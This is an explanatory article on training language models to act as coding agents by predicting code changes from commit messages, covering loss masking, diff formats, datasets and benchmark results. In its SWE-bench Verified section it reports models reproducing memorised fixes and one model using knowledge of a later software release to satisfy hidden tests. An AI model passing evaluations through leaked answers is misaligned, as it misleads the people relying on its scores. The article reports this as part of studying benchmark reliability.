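# Training language models to be agents by predicting actions, such as code changes from commit messages

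## What does it mean to train a model on actions instead of text?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it by next-token prediction. They split each document into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, adjust the model to assign a higher probability to the token that came next. Most of what a model can do after this first stage of training, from grammar to Python, comes from repeating this process over a very large amount of text.

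Much of the text used to train language models is the finished product of somebody's work. Action prediction is the proposal to train models on the work itself. Each training example records the information a person or program had and what they did next, and the model learns to reproduce that action. Software is the natural place to try this because programmers keep unusually good records of their changes and attach a short note to each one about its purpose.

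### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder with a history recorded by a tool such as Git. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison describes a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes to one or more files, with a message and the author's name. The changes appear as a diff, which *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) defines as the difference between two versions of the code, usually in one or more chunks with file paths.

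Suppose that a file called lists.py contains a function meant to return the last item of a list:

```
def last(items):
    return items[len(items)]
```

Python counts positions from zero. A list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, so this function asks for position 3 and crashes. A developer repairs it, writes the message "Fix index error in last()", and saves the commit. Git shows this diff:

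```
--- a/lists.py
+++ b/lists.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def last(items):
-    return items[len(items)]
+    return items[-1]
```

The minus sign marks the line the developer removed, and the plus sign marks the line that replaced it (in Python, position -1 means the last item). The unmarked line is context.

On GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, the developer would usually submit this as a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. Maintainers review it before accepting it. It often links to an issue, here perhaps a user's complaint that last() crashes on every list, and it might include a second commit that adds a test. Anyone who opens lists.py a year later sees only items[-1] and can't tell from the file that there was a bug or how somebody fixed it.

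### Agents and the stages of training

An agent is a model run in a loop. Software around the model, known as the harness or scaffold, supplies instructions and a set of tools. The model picks an action, such as searching for a file or running the tests, the harness carries it out and returns the result (the observation), and the model acts again with the earlier steps in view. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of how to train models for this kind of work, writes the choice of action at step t as

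a_t ~ π(a | h_{t−1}, q)

Here q is the description of the problem, h_{t−1} is the list of earlier actions and observations, and π is the model's probability distribution over possible next actions. The full record of a run is called a trajectory. In a trajectory for the bug above, the model might search for "def last", read lists.py, change the line, run the tests, see them pass, and stop. Predicting the diff of a single commit covers only the edit step, and the model is given the right file at the start.

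Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy recorded actions by supervised learning, and it is a common way to start training an agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Critical Training* that it teaches an agent what to do but not why, since the model never compares a good action with a worse one, and accurate copying alone does not guarantee competent action.

Developers can train a model on records of actions at several stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on text of every kind. Mid-training comes next and is still large, but it uses data selected for some purpose; the corpus in *daVinci-Dev* has 73.1 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a much smaller set of demonstrations of the behaviour the developers want. All three stages ordinarily train the model to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes its own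 attempts, which are scored (for code, often with a set of tests), and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Action prediction, as this literature describes it, takes place in the stages before RL.

### The task in symbols

Write s for the source code before the change, m for the commit message and d for the diff. Training should find the model parameters that maximise

log p(d | s, m)

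added up over all the commits in the training set. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the diff the developer really made, once it has read the old source and the message. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, describe exactly this arrangement: the input joins one file to one commit message, and the model predicts the diff, provided that file and diff are short enough for the model to take in together.

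The objective looks new, but ordinary pretraining may already contain it. Take a document that happens to hold the old source, the message and the diff, in that order. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(s, m, d) = log p(s) + log p(m | s) + log p(d | s, m)

and the last term is the action-prediction objective. Anyone who pretrains a model on such documents is training it to predict actions, whether or not they had that in mind. So the proposal usually leaves the loss function alone. It changes which documents go into the training set, how each one is laid out, and how much each part of it counts.

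The choice of documents matters because a finished file, which contains only the new version of the code, contributes nothing to the last term. The order within each document matters too. If the diff comes before the message, the chain rule gives log p(m | s, d) as the last term instead, which trains the model to describe a change that somebody has already made. That is a separate research problem with its own literature, and a model that describes diffs well may not be good at writing them.

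For the weighting, number the tokens of the whole document x_1, x_2 and so on. The general form of the loss is

L = Σ_t −w_t log p(x_t | x_before_t)

where each weight w_t is either 0 or 1. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary pretraining. Setting the weights to 0 on the source and the message, and to 1 on the diff, gives what practitioners call loss masking. The model still reads the masked tokens and conditions on them, but training does not push it to produce them.

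Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the file has 2,000 tokens, the message 10 and the diff 90. Without the mask, the diff supplies about 4% of the terms in the sum, and most of the rest come from code that the developer didn't change. With the mask, the diff supplies all of them. Lehman and colleagues count only the diff tokens so that the model learns to predict the change rather than memorise the file and the message. However, a model also learns about source code by predicting it, and masking out the file removes that practice.

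The objective depends on the assumption that a commit message states what a human intended and the patch carries out that intention. Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this a working hypothesis in *AgentPack*, and add that much of the data collected so far fits it badly. Messages are terse, people mix unrelated edits in one commit, and many commits come from simple rule-based bots. If the message in the example had been "fix", the model would have had to work out from the code alone what needed fixing.

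Each commit also records only one answer. The developer could have written `items[len(items) - 1]`, which works just as well. A model that splits its probability evenly between that version and the recorded one gets a higher loss than a model that puts it all on the recorded one, although a programmer would accept either.

### The case for training on changes

Google researchers Maniatis and Tarlow (2023) argue for training on actions in *Large sequence models for software development activities*. They write that software improves in small steps, as developers edit, run tests, repair broken builds and answer reviewers, and that finished code has no record of these steps for a model to learn from. Google's internal tools had logged the steps for decades, and the researchers used the logs to train a system called DIDACT. They represented every activity as a state (a code file) and an intent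 (such as a reviewer's comment or a compiler error) that lead to an action. They wrote the actions in a small language of their own, so the model can rename a variable in dozens of places by predicting one action instead of dozens of edits.

One of their examples shows why a snapshot of the code may not be enough to predict the next edit. A function's body uses a parameter that is missing from its definition. If the developer deleted the parameter on purpose and hasn't finished cleaning up, the next edit should remove the leftover uses. If the deletion was a mistake, the next edit should put the parameter back. The file is the same in both cases, but the history of recent edits is different, so a model that receives the history can continue correctly.

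That example shows that records of change carry information that finished files lack, but neither it nor the rest of the post establishes that training on them makes a model a better programmer. Maniatis and Tarlow report three tools in use inside Google and enthusiastic feedback from thousands of developers, but they don't compare their model with a similar one trained only on finished code. Google has continued to use such records, and Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* lists fine-grained edits, build outcomes, fixes to pasted code and replies to code review among the data the company trains on.

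The phrase "Train on Changes, Not on Code" comes from the title of a newsletter post in *Free Idea* by Kent Beck, a programmer best known for his work on test-driven development. Beck complains that coding assistants over-build. They keep code for "backwards compatibility" in projects with nothing to be compatible with, and they add factories and registries (patterns for organising large programs) to small programs that don't need them. He attributes this to training on snapshots of big codebases, which contain such techniques but don't show when each one became more useful than annoying. He also finds that assistants try to build the finished system all at once and get stuck, whereas an experienced programmer would take small steps and keep the program working throughout.

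Beck's remedy starts with codebases that grew through many small, safe changes, and trains the model on the diffs as well as the code. Trainers would then break those diffs into smaller changes, such as single refactorings (changes to the structure of code that leave its behaviour alone) and single changes of behaviour backed by a test. Finally, they would express every change as an operation on the program's syntax tree instead of as lines of text. Beck also suggests generating many possible successors to a program, keeping the promising ones and letting the model learn which changes lead to them, which is closer to reinforcement learning than to copying.

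Beck calls this complete speculation and says he has never trained a large model. The weaker part is his diagnosis, which assumes that the over-building comes from snapshots when it could as easily come from later stages of training. One commenter liked the idea but saw a practical difficulty, because programmers often cut corners along the way and few codebases were written by people who cared more about the quality of each step than about the result. Another thought that good instructions in the prompt could achieve much of the same effect, but Beck had already tried system prompts, and they only sometimes produced a little of the behaviour he wanted.

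*daVinci-Dev* extends the argument to commits. The history of a pull request shows which files a developer changed, but not how the developer found them, what else they read first, or how a failing test altered the plan. On that view, a model trained on diffs has seen more than one trained on finished files, but still much less than an agent needs.

It is hard to say who had the idea first, but it certainly predates Beck's post. Lehman and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, say they did not invent diff models. CarperAI's *Diff Models* (2023), which announced three such models trained on millions of GitHub commits, credits earlier ones to Ray and McCandlish at OpenAI in 2020. In *CommitBART* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues pretrained a model on more than 7.99 million commits in seven programming languages to understand and generate commits.

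These early projects were mostly meant to produce an editing tool. Lehman and colleagues needed a way to make sensible random changes to programs in an evolutionary search, and they tested their diff model on a short function with up to five bugs. The conventional method, which alters code at random, never repaired all five in one step in 100,000 trials, but a diff model with 300 million parameters, tiny by present standards, did. General models from OpenAI's public service, given suitable prompts or used in an editing mode, did better still on the same function. Because these were separate models rather than one model trained two ways, the result is only weak evidence against training on diffs. It does show that a model can learn to edit code competently without dedicated training on diffs.

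In the comments under *quick thoughts on scalable oversight super human feedback*, an Alignment Forum post, one participant argued that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and tasks with an "agentic supervision signal" probably will not get agents for a long time, if ever. Another replied that simple scaffolding around a system that only answers questions would be enough to make it an agent. The exchange does not mention code changes, but if recorded actions count as an agentic supervision signal, the first commenter's worry applies directly to action prediction. Whether copying people is a safer route to agents than the alternatives is a separate dispute.

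### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Research on coding agents has relied heavily on one benchmark, *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that turned at least one test from failing to passing. For each problem, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. To solve the problem, the patch must pass every test that the real fix turned from failing to passing, as well as a set of regression tests (a median of 51 per problem) that check whether anything else broke.

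Scoring by tests allows correct answers that differ from the recorded one. For example, a test that checks whether last([3]) returns 3 accepts both items[-1] and items[len(items) - 1]. The input also differs a little from the input in training, because a user who files an issue usually describes a symptom, whereas the author of a commit message already has the fix.

Jimenez and colleagues tested action prediction on their own benchmark by fine-tuning CodeLlama, an open model that tended to answer the benchmark's requests with placeholders or unrelated code. They used about 10,000 examples to train it to produce the patch a human had written, given the issue and the relevant files. When a keyword search chose the files, the larger version of the resulting model, SWE-Llama, resolved 0.70% of the problems, while Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 1.97%. But SWE-Llama's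 patches applied to the code without error more often, 54% of the time against 43%. When the researchers supplied the files that the real fix had edited, the gap narrowed, with SWE-Llama resolving 91 problems and Claude 2 resolving 110. Fine-tuning had taught the model to write valid patches, but helped it less with finding the code to change.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned subset of SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed sound. The subset was the standard measure of progress for about a year and a half. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

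Faulty tests were part of the reason. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. In one case, they import a function named get_annotation, which isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for extra features. One pull request had dealt with three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. OpenAI audited only these hard problems, but the flawed ones it found, about 82, make up 16% of all 500 in the benchmark. That is already more than the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

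The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and the Google model needed only a task's identifier to do so. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, its reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required.

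The harness affects the score as well. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested did significantly better. It also runs only 484 of the 500 problems, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. Published scores are hard to compare unless they come from the same set-up.

Leaked answers are an especially awkward problem for action prediction. The reference solution to every problem on the benchmark is a merged pull request on GitHub, and these researchers train on merged pull requests. Carelessly collected training data would contain the exact diff that solves a test problem, next to a description of it. Jimenez and colleagues therefore drew their training data from 37 other repositories, and *daVinci-Dev* removes every pull request from a repository in SWE-bench Verified. Neither step can remove the effect of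 any answers in the base model's original pretraining data. Comparing two versions of the same base model in the same harness partly avoids this problem, since both versions start with the same exposure, and it gives better evidence about a training method than any single score.

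## How does a commit become a training example?

Before anyone can train a model on log p(d | s, m), somebody has to cut commits into an old source s, a message m and a diff d. Git keeps all three. The people who prepare the data still have to choose the repositories, decide how much of each project the model sees, and settle on a way to write down the change. The repair of last() can serve as the specimen. Suppose that lists.py now has three functions and belongs to a library of a few dozen files:

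```
def first(items):
    return items[0]

def last(items):
    return items[len(items)]

def middle(items):
    return items[len(items) // 2]
```

The developer changes the fifth line to `return items[-1]` and saves the commit with the message "Fix index error in last()".

### From repository to training text

Many public repositories are coursework, abandoned experiments or copies, so dataset builders look for signs that other programmers found a project useful. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), a family of coding models with 8 billion parameters, ByteDance's Seed team kept repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from other users), 10 forks (copies for separate development), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. This left about 140,000 repositories with 74 million commits. CarperAI also required 100 stars, along with a permissive licence, one of 22 popular languages and a commit message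 of more than 10 characters, which excludes messages such as "fix". In its *Diff-Codegen-6B v2 Model Card*, CarperAI says it expects the model to perform poorly in rarer languages, such as Lean and Coq, because the training data leaves out less popular repositories and long files.

The next step is to get the source code from before the change. Git records each commit's parent (the commit that came before it), so a script can retrieve the parent's version of lists.py and compare it with the new version to get the diff. CarperAI cloned every repository in its dataset to do this. Merge commits and commits that add files need special handling, because a merge commit has two parents and a new file has no earlier version. If the script took lists.py from the latest version of the project by mistake, the prompt would contain the answer.

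The builders then choose how much code to give the model as context. The simplest choice is the changed file alone, which Lehman and colleagues used. CarperAI did the same and split any commit that changed several files into one example per file. Its models could take in only 2,048 tokens, and about half of the files were too long. When the team cropped each file to the changed lines and their surroundings, 95% of the dataset fitted and the number of training tokens doubled, from 1.09 to 2.18 billion, but the resulting model was significantly worse. The team thinks this happened because a model often needs to see the whole function or class that a change relies on.

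Giving the model the right file also removes part of the job. The Seed team made the task harder, and closer to what an agent faces. In *Seed-Coder*, the model reads the commit message, the project's README, its directory tree and five files from the old version of the code, and it has to predict both the paths of the files that changed and the changes themselves. Write R for that context and f for the list of changed paths. By the chain rule,

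log p(f, d | m, R) = log p(f | m, R) + log p(d | f, m, R)

The first term trains the model to find the code to change, and the second trains it to make the change. In the SWE-Llama experiment, where the training examples already contained the relevant files, fine-tuning did little to improve the model's ability to find code.

The team picked the five files with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks a document higher when it contains more of the query's words. It gives rare words extra weight and lowers the scores of long documents. If the query is the commit message, BM25 may rank a file of error classes above lists.py because of the word "error". If lists.py isn't in the top five, the directory tree still shows that the file exists, but the model has to predict a change to code it hasn't seen. In describing the data, the team doesn't report how often this happens.

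Written out, the example might look like this (the labels are invented):

```
README:         Small helpers for lists, dates and reports.
ALL FILES:      README.md, dates.py, errors.py, lists.py, report.py, ...
FILE CONTENTS:  (errors.py, lists.py and three others, in full)
MESSAGE:        Fix index error in last()
----------------------------------------------------------------
CHANGED FILES:  lists.py
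CHANGES:        (the edit)
```

CarperAI used a shorter layout, with four tags to mark the file name, the old file, the message and the diff. With loss masking, every token above the dashed line gets a weight of 0. The Seed team doesn't mention a mask when describing its commit data, so its model may also have been trained to predict the READMEs and the old source files.

The same commit can appear many times, because forks copy a project's history and maintainers copy fixes between release branches. Zi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that up to 70% of the code on GitHub is duplicated, and that JavaScript is the worst case, mainly because programmers accidentally save a folder of other people's packages into their own repositories. For ordinary code files, the Seed team removed exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies with MinHash, which compares small fingerprints of two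 files to estimate how much text they share. Removing these copies and applying a syntax check cut the raw code by about 98%.

The team deduplicated the commits too, which left about 100 billion tokens. That would average about 1,350 tokens per commit across all 74 million commits, which leaves little room for a README, a directory tree and five files. Either the cleaning removed a large share of the commits or the team truncated the context.

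The last step is to remove anything that overlaps with the benchmarks. The Seed team removed every document that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark. They name seven benchmarks and then write "etc.", but SWE-bench isn't among those named. The 12 projects behind SWE-bench are popular enough to pass the repository thresholds easily, so some of its answers may be in the commit data unless the filter also covered it. Even if it did, the filter could miss those answers if it compared only the text of the issues, since a commit need not repeat the words of the issue it fixes. The *daVinci-Dev* rule of dropping whole repositories loses some good data but doesn't depend on matching words.

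### Three ways to write the same edit

The last field of the example, the edit, can take several forms. As a unified diff, with the usual three lines of context on each side, the repair looks like this:

```
--- a/lists.py
+++ b/lists.py
@@ -2,7 +2,7 @@
     return items[0]
 
 def last(items):
-    return items[len(items)]
+    return items[-1]
 
 def middle(items):
     return items[len(items) // 2]
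```

A search-and-replace block quotes the old text and gives the new text:

```
lists.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return items[len(items)]
=======
    return items[-1]
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The third option is to write out the whole file again with the line corrected:

```
def first(items):
    return items[0]

def last(items):
    return items[-1]

def middle(items):
    return items[len(items) // 2]
```

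For a file this small the rewrite is shorter than the diff. In a file of 300 lines, the comparison changes completely:

| Format | Lines to write, 8-line file | Lines to write, 300-line file | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified diff | 11 | 11 | The line counts in the header are wrong, or a context line doesn't match the file |
| Search-and-replace block | 6 | 6 | The search text differs from the file by a space, or occurs in it twice |
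| Rewritten file | 8 | 300 | The file always saves, but the model may drop or alter lines that nobody asked it to change |

The numbers in the diff's third line mean that the hunk (one block of changes) starts at line 2 and covers seven lines, both before and after the edit. A model writes from left to right, so it has to write these counts before the lines they describe. Git rejects the patch if the counts are wrong, but it can still apply a patch with the wrong starting line if it finds the context elsewhere in the file. CarperAI noticed that its larger models wrote accurate line numbers, and suggested that users could supply this header line to tell the model where to edit and how many lines to add.

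To write a search-and-replace block, a model doesn't have to count lines, but it must copy the existing code exactly. *LEVI* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to evolve programs, has the model rewrite the whole program by default and use these blocks when the program is so large that rewriting it would be wasteful. The prompt tells the model to copy the search text exactly, including the indentation, and to keep each block between 5 and 20 lines long. The coding agent Cline also has one tool for writing whole files and another for targeted replacements. According to Cline's *Improving Diff Edits by 10%*, a new algorithm for applying the replacements, with prompts adjusted to each model, raised their success rate by more than 10% on average. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that replacements had failed often enough to be worth fixing.

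The format also affects training. Even with the prompt masked out, 299 of the 300 lines in a rewritten file are copied from the prompt. A model soon learns to copy, so those lines add little to the loss, but each one still takes computation and space that another example could have used. By comparison, one line in six of the search-and-replace block is new code.

### The first diff models and what they improved on

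Lehman and colleagues compared their diff model with random mutation on buggy code. They also used it in an evolutionary search for two-dimensional robots made of weights and springs, each described by a short Python program. The model's training data contained no such programs. At each step, the search took an existing robot, gave its code to the model with one of three vague commit messages (such as "Small change to make_walker function"), and ran the result in a simulator. It kept the best robot for each of 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass. Starting from a single handwritten robot, most runs found robots for nearly all of these combinations.

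Fine-tuning the diff model on its own diffs that the search had accepted then raised performance sharply. Each accepted diff came with a measured result, but a commit shows only that somebody chose to save the change, so commit history can't supply this kind of training.

CarperAI used a better baseline to judge whether models learn anything from commits. It fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen, an open code model from Salesforce, on its commit data and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning. The test was 1,000 Python bugs, some real and some artificial. Each model had one attempt per bug, and an answer counted as correct only if the repaired function matched the recorded fix character for character.

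| Model size | CodeGen, no commit training | Diff model, no mask | Diff model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 2 billion | 3.8% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 6 billion | 4.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |

Without the mask, training on commits roughly halved the score. With it, the models scored about the same as before, and the 6-billion-parameter model fixed only three more bugs per thousand than plain CodeGen. Exact matching may hide some of the benefit, since it rejects a correct repair that differs from the recorded one. But on the small parity function from the Lehman experiments, where the team checked the code by running it, the masked models were also about as good as CodeGen, and only the smallest did better. The effect of masking is the more useful result, because masking changed which tokens counted toward the loss without changing the data.

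*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used commits for a different purpose, to teach a model to follow instructions. A well-written commit message, such as "Fix index error in last()", reads like a request, and the diff is the response. The paper collected 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages and used this material to tune StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model. It compared the comm/it data with other sets of instructions, some from people and some from models. The best result was 46.2% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, with one attempt per problem. That was the highest score at the time for any model not trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

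The result shows that commits can compete with other kinds of instruction data, but not what training on the change itself adds, because the baselines used different instructions rather than the same code in finished form. Zi and colleagues note that filtering the collection for quality left only 2 gigabytes for fine-tuning, about 1/2,000 of the original, and that the collection stops in 2016 and contains only commits that change a single file.

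### Commits at the scale of pretraining

By 2025 the method had moved from small fine-tuning runs into the main training of a model. The *Seed-Coder* models trained on 6 trillion tokens. The first 5 trillion were web pages about code and mathematics, followed by source code. The commits were in the last trillion, a stage the team calls continued pretraining, which corresponds to mid-training. If each commit appeared once, commits made up about a tenth of that stage.

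The finished model solved 50.5% of CanItEdit, a benchmark of 105 handwritten editing tasks, matching the best of the other models with around 8 billion parameters. *Seed-Coder* also tests the model on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses. Agentless takes the model through a fixed routine of locating the fault, writing a repair and checking it, while OpenHands lets the model decide what to do at each step. With Agentless, the model solved 19.2% of the problems, against 14.6% for Qwen3-8B, the next best model of its size. With OpenHands, it solved 11.2%, while Qwen3-8B solved 3.4%, or 8.6% when allowed to reason at length first.

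Agentless has a model find the files and then write the change, which is almost exactly what the commit examples train, so a model trained on them should do well with it. But the team doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the commits. It does compare data with and without its main innovation, a filter that uses a language model to score the quality of code files, and the models trained on filtered data did better. The instruct model was also fine-tuned on 3 million supervised examples and trained on preferences between answers. Any of these could explain its lead over models from other companies, and the published scores don't show how much the 100 billion tokens of commits contributed.

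### Edits without commits

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) ran a more controlled test, without commits, in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*. They argue that commits reflect how often programmers save their work rather than how they write it. Models at the time produced poor diffs, and the code editor Cursor had its models rewrite whole files instead. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of data showing one edit after another. They made their own data with LintSeq, an algorithm that takes a finished program and generates a sequence of synthetic edits that builds it.

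LintSeq works backwards. Take this program:

```
def last(items):
    return items[-1]
print(last([3, 4]))
```

The algorithm deletes a random line and then runs a linter, a tool that looks for errors such as bad syntax and undefined names without running the code. If the deletion caused new errors, the algorithm deletes the affected lines too, and repeats the check until no new errors appear. It then picks another line and continues until no lines are left. No other line depends on the last one, so if the algorithm starts there, it deletes only that line and removes the function in the next step. If it starts with either line of the function, the other two lines stop working, and it deletes them in the same step.

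Played forwards, the first case becomes two edits: insert the function, then insert the line that calls it. In general, if y_1, y_2 and so on are the successive versions of a program y, Δ is the operation that computes a diff, and ε is the empty file, the training target is

δ_y = (Δ(ε, y_1), Δ(y_1, y_2), …, Δ(y_{j−1}, y))

Applying these diffs in order rebuilds the program, and no intermediate version contains an error that isn't also in the finished program. The model still writes all the diffs in one pass, with a marker between them.

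Piterbarg and colleagues took about 88,900 instructions with matching Python programs and generated five edit sequences for each program. They fine-tuned each of six models twice for the same number of steps, once on the whole programs and once on the edits. Because the two datasets have the same content and differ only in layout, this is the clearest comparison of edits with finished code among these projects.

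Models trained on the edit version mostly scored higher. The two smallest, which the team pretrained itself, scored 12.8% instead of 9.1% and 13.4% instead of 11.3% on HumanEval. With standard errors of up to 2.6 points, neither gain is conclusive alone, but the edit version also did better on a second benchmark. For the four larger models, which had 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, the average gain over four benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 points. The advantage grew when the models had more attempts. With ten tries per problem, the smallest model scored 20.6% instead of 13.5% on HumanEval, which the researchers attribute to greater variety in its programs.

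Training on five versions of every program might produce more variety whatever the edits looked like. A control experiment partly addresses this by using another dataset of the same size, with about the same number of edits per program, but with lines deleted at random and no linter. At high sampling temperatures, where the model's choices are more random, the small models trained on this dataset solved about 30% fewer HumanEval problems than the LintSeq models did. So the order of the edits matters, and it helps if each one leaves a working fragment. Cleaner syntax doesn't explain the gain, because on HumanEval the LintSeq models made more errors of the kind a linter catches than the models trained on whole programs.

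All LintSeq edits are insertions, so a model trained only on them couldn't repair last(), which requires deleting a line. The researchers suggest mixing in human commits to supply the deletions. No programmer made the edits in the data, so the experiment is evidence for writing code as a series of edits, but it doesn't test the value of recording what people did.

### Noisy commits and the turn to coding agents

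Human developers sometimes combine unrelated changes in a single "tangled" commit. Suppose the developer who repaired last() had also renamed a function in report.py and committed both changes under the same message. The objective would penalise the model for failing to predict the rename, even though its input doesn't mention one. Over many such examples, the model may learn to make changes that nobody requested. Filtering by message length doesn't catch tangled commits, because a message can be long enough and still describe only part of the change. Commits by older, rule-based bots can also look tidy, but they mostly update configuration files and contain little programming.

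Coding agents now write commits too, and Zi and colleagues built AgentPack from these commits. They searched GitHub's public record of activity between April and mid-August 2025 for signs of three agents. Claude Code usually signs its commit messages as a co-author, OpenAI's Codex links to the original conversation in its pull requests, and Cursor's agent appears as the author of its commits. The researchers downloaded the repositories, kept only changes that had reached the project's main branch, and removed the folder of third-party JavaScript packages, leaving 1.3 million changes.

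The changes in AgentPack are much larger than those in earlier collections, and their descriptions are longer. The median change adds or removes 70 lines across two files and has a 323-character message, compared with 4 lines in one file and a 43-character message in the filtered OctoPack data. The AgentPack paper treats a merge as a rough quality check by a human, since maintainers reject bad work, though this check may mean little in a one-person project.

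To test the data, they took changes that touched Python and left out any longer than 4,096 tokens. This gave 118,848 examples. The prompt contained the message and the old code, the model had to write the new code, and the loss ignored the prompt. Where a patch covered only parts of a file, an ellipsis stood for the rest. They fine-tuned two sizes of DeepSeekCoder and compared them with EditCoder, which starts from the same models but learned from human commits. Cassano and colleagues had assembled those commits for *Can It Edit?*, the work that also introduced the CanItEdit benchmark. HumanEvalFix, the other benchmark, asks for repairs to functions with deliberate bugs. The scores are the share of problems solved in one attempt:

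| Base model | Fine-tuning data | HumanEvalFix | CanItEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | None | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| | Human commits (EditCoder) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| | AgentPack | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Human commits (EditCoder) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| | AgentPack | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of commit improved on the base model in every comparison. This is a better result for commit training than CarperAI's, but the base models had not been tuned to follow instructions, so part of the gain may come from learning what an editing request looks like. The evidence that agents' commits are better than human ones is weaker. The small model gained 12 points on HumanEvalFix, but the other differences are between 1 and 3 points, and Zi and colleagues' own scores for EditCoder differed from the published ones by up to 2 points. AgentPack's examples were also longer,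 more recent and more numerous than the 43,971 in the human set. Without a run that matches the two sets for size, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having an agent as co-author.

The detailed messages may also make the task too easy. In one example from the dataset, Cursor's agent explains that an advertising service returns an account's status as the number 2 where the code expects the word "ENABLED", and lists what each number means. A model that reads this before predicting the diff already has the diagnosis, so it gets practice in turning a precise description into code but much less in working out what is wrong.

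AgentPack leaves out the programmer's original request, the agent's searches and test runs, and often the files and conversation that the agent relied on. Most failed attempts are also missing, because people rarely commit them. The data does include the agents' habits, good or bad.

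## What does a finished code change leave out, and can it be put back?

Human commits have the same gaps as the agents' commits in AgentPack. Suppose that the developer who repaired last() started from a user's complaint that the monthly report crashes, and that the work went like this:

```
1. Opened report.py, where the crash appears, and found a call to last().
2. Added a check for empty lists to report.py. Ran the tests: still failing.
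3. Undid that change, searched for "def last" and opened lists.py.
4. Changed items[len(items)] to items[-1]. Ran the tests: all passing.
5. Committed with the message "Fix index error in last()".
```

Git keeps the edit from step 4 and the message from step 5. Someone who reads the commit later can't tell that the developer opened report.py first, tried a fix there and learned from a failing test that it didn't work.

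In symbols, the log probability of a whole trajectory, given the problem q, splits into two sums:

log p(a_1, o_1, …, a_T, o_T | q) = Σ_t log p(a_t | h_{t−1}, q) + Σ_t log p(o_t | a_t, h_{t−1}, q)

The first sum covers the agent's choices, and the second covers what the environment returns. A commit supplies only the edits that survived to the end, which belong to the first sum, and the old contents of the changed files, which belong to the second. To train on the rest, researchers have to work out the missing steps afterwards, or run an agent and record what it does.

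### How much gets lost before a commit

In *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*, Negara, Vakilian and colleagues measured part of what a finished code change leaves out. They collected 1,652 hours of work from 24 Java programmers, about half of them students, who installed a recorder in their code editors. They counted every addition, deletion or update of a node in the program's syntax tree as one change.

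Among the 15 programmers whose commits the recorder could observe, 37% of changes never reached the repository because a later change overwrote them. For example, a programmer might change a constant from 5 to 4.9 and then to 4.89 before committing, so the repository would show only 4.89. About 78% of the lost changes were ordinary edits like this one. In the rest, the programmers were undoing something or commenting code out and back in. People often do this while debugging, so these changes may particularly interest anyone training an agent.

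The 37% includes more than failed attempts, since a programmer who renames a variable twice also adds to it. The recorder also captured 9,639 test sessions, which version control doesn't save. Negara and colleagues found that 24% of the committed changes came after the programmer's last test run, but it's impossible to tell which ones from the commits alone.

### Kimi-Dev: finding and editing as separate skills

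In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply some of the missing steps. The team, from Moonshot AI and several universities, started with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, an open general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters. They split the work of resolving an issue between a BugFixer, which writes the patch, and a TestWriter, which writes a test that reproduces the bug. Both roles need to find the right files and then edit them, and the team taught these two skills in separate examples that follow the fixed routine of Agentless.

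The mid-training data came from merged pull requests in repositories with at least five stars, outside the projects in SWE-bench:

| Data | Tokens collected | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Diff patches | 50 billion | In one example, the list of files to change; in another, the finished edit to those files |
| Commit packs | 20 billion | The commits of a pull request in order, each message followed by its change |
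| Synthetic reasoning | 10 billion | A model's reasoning about which files to change |
| Synthetic agent interactions | 10 billion | Searches, file views and edits in the form of a trajectory |

The team repeated the synthetic data four times, which brought the total to about 150 billion tokens and made synthetic data more than half of what the model was trained on.

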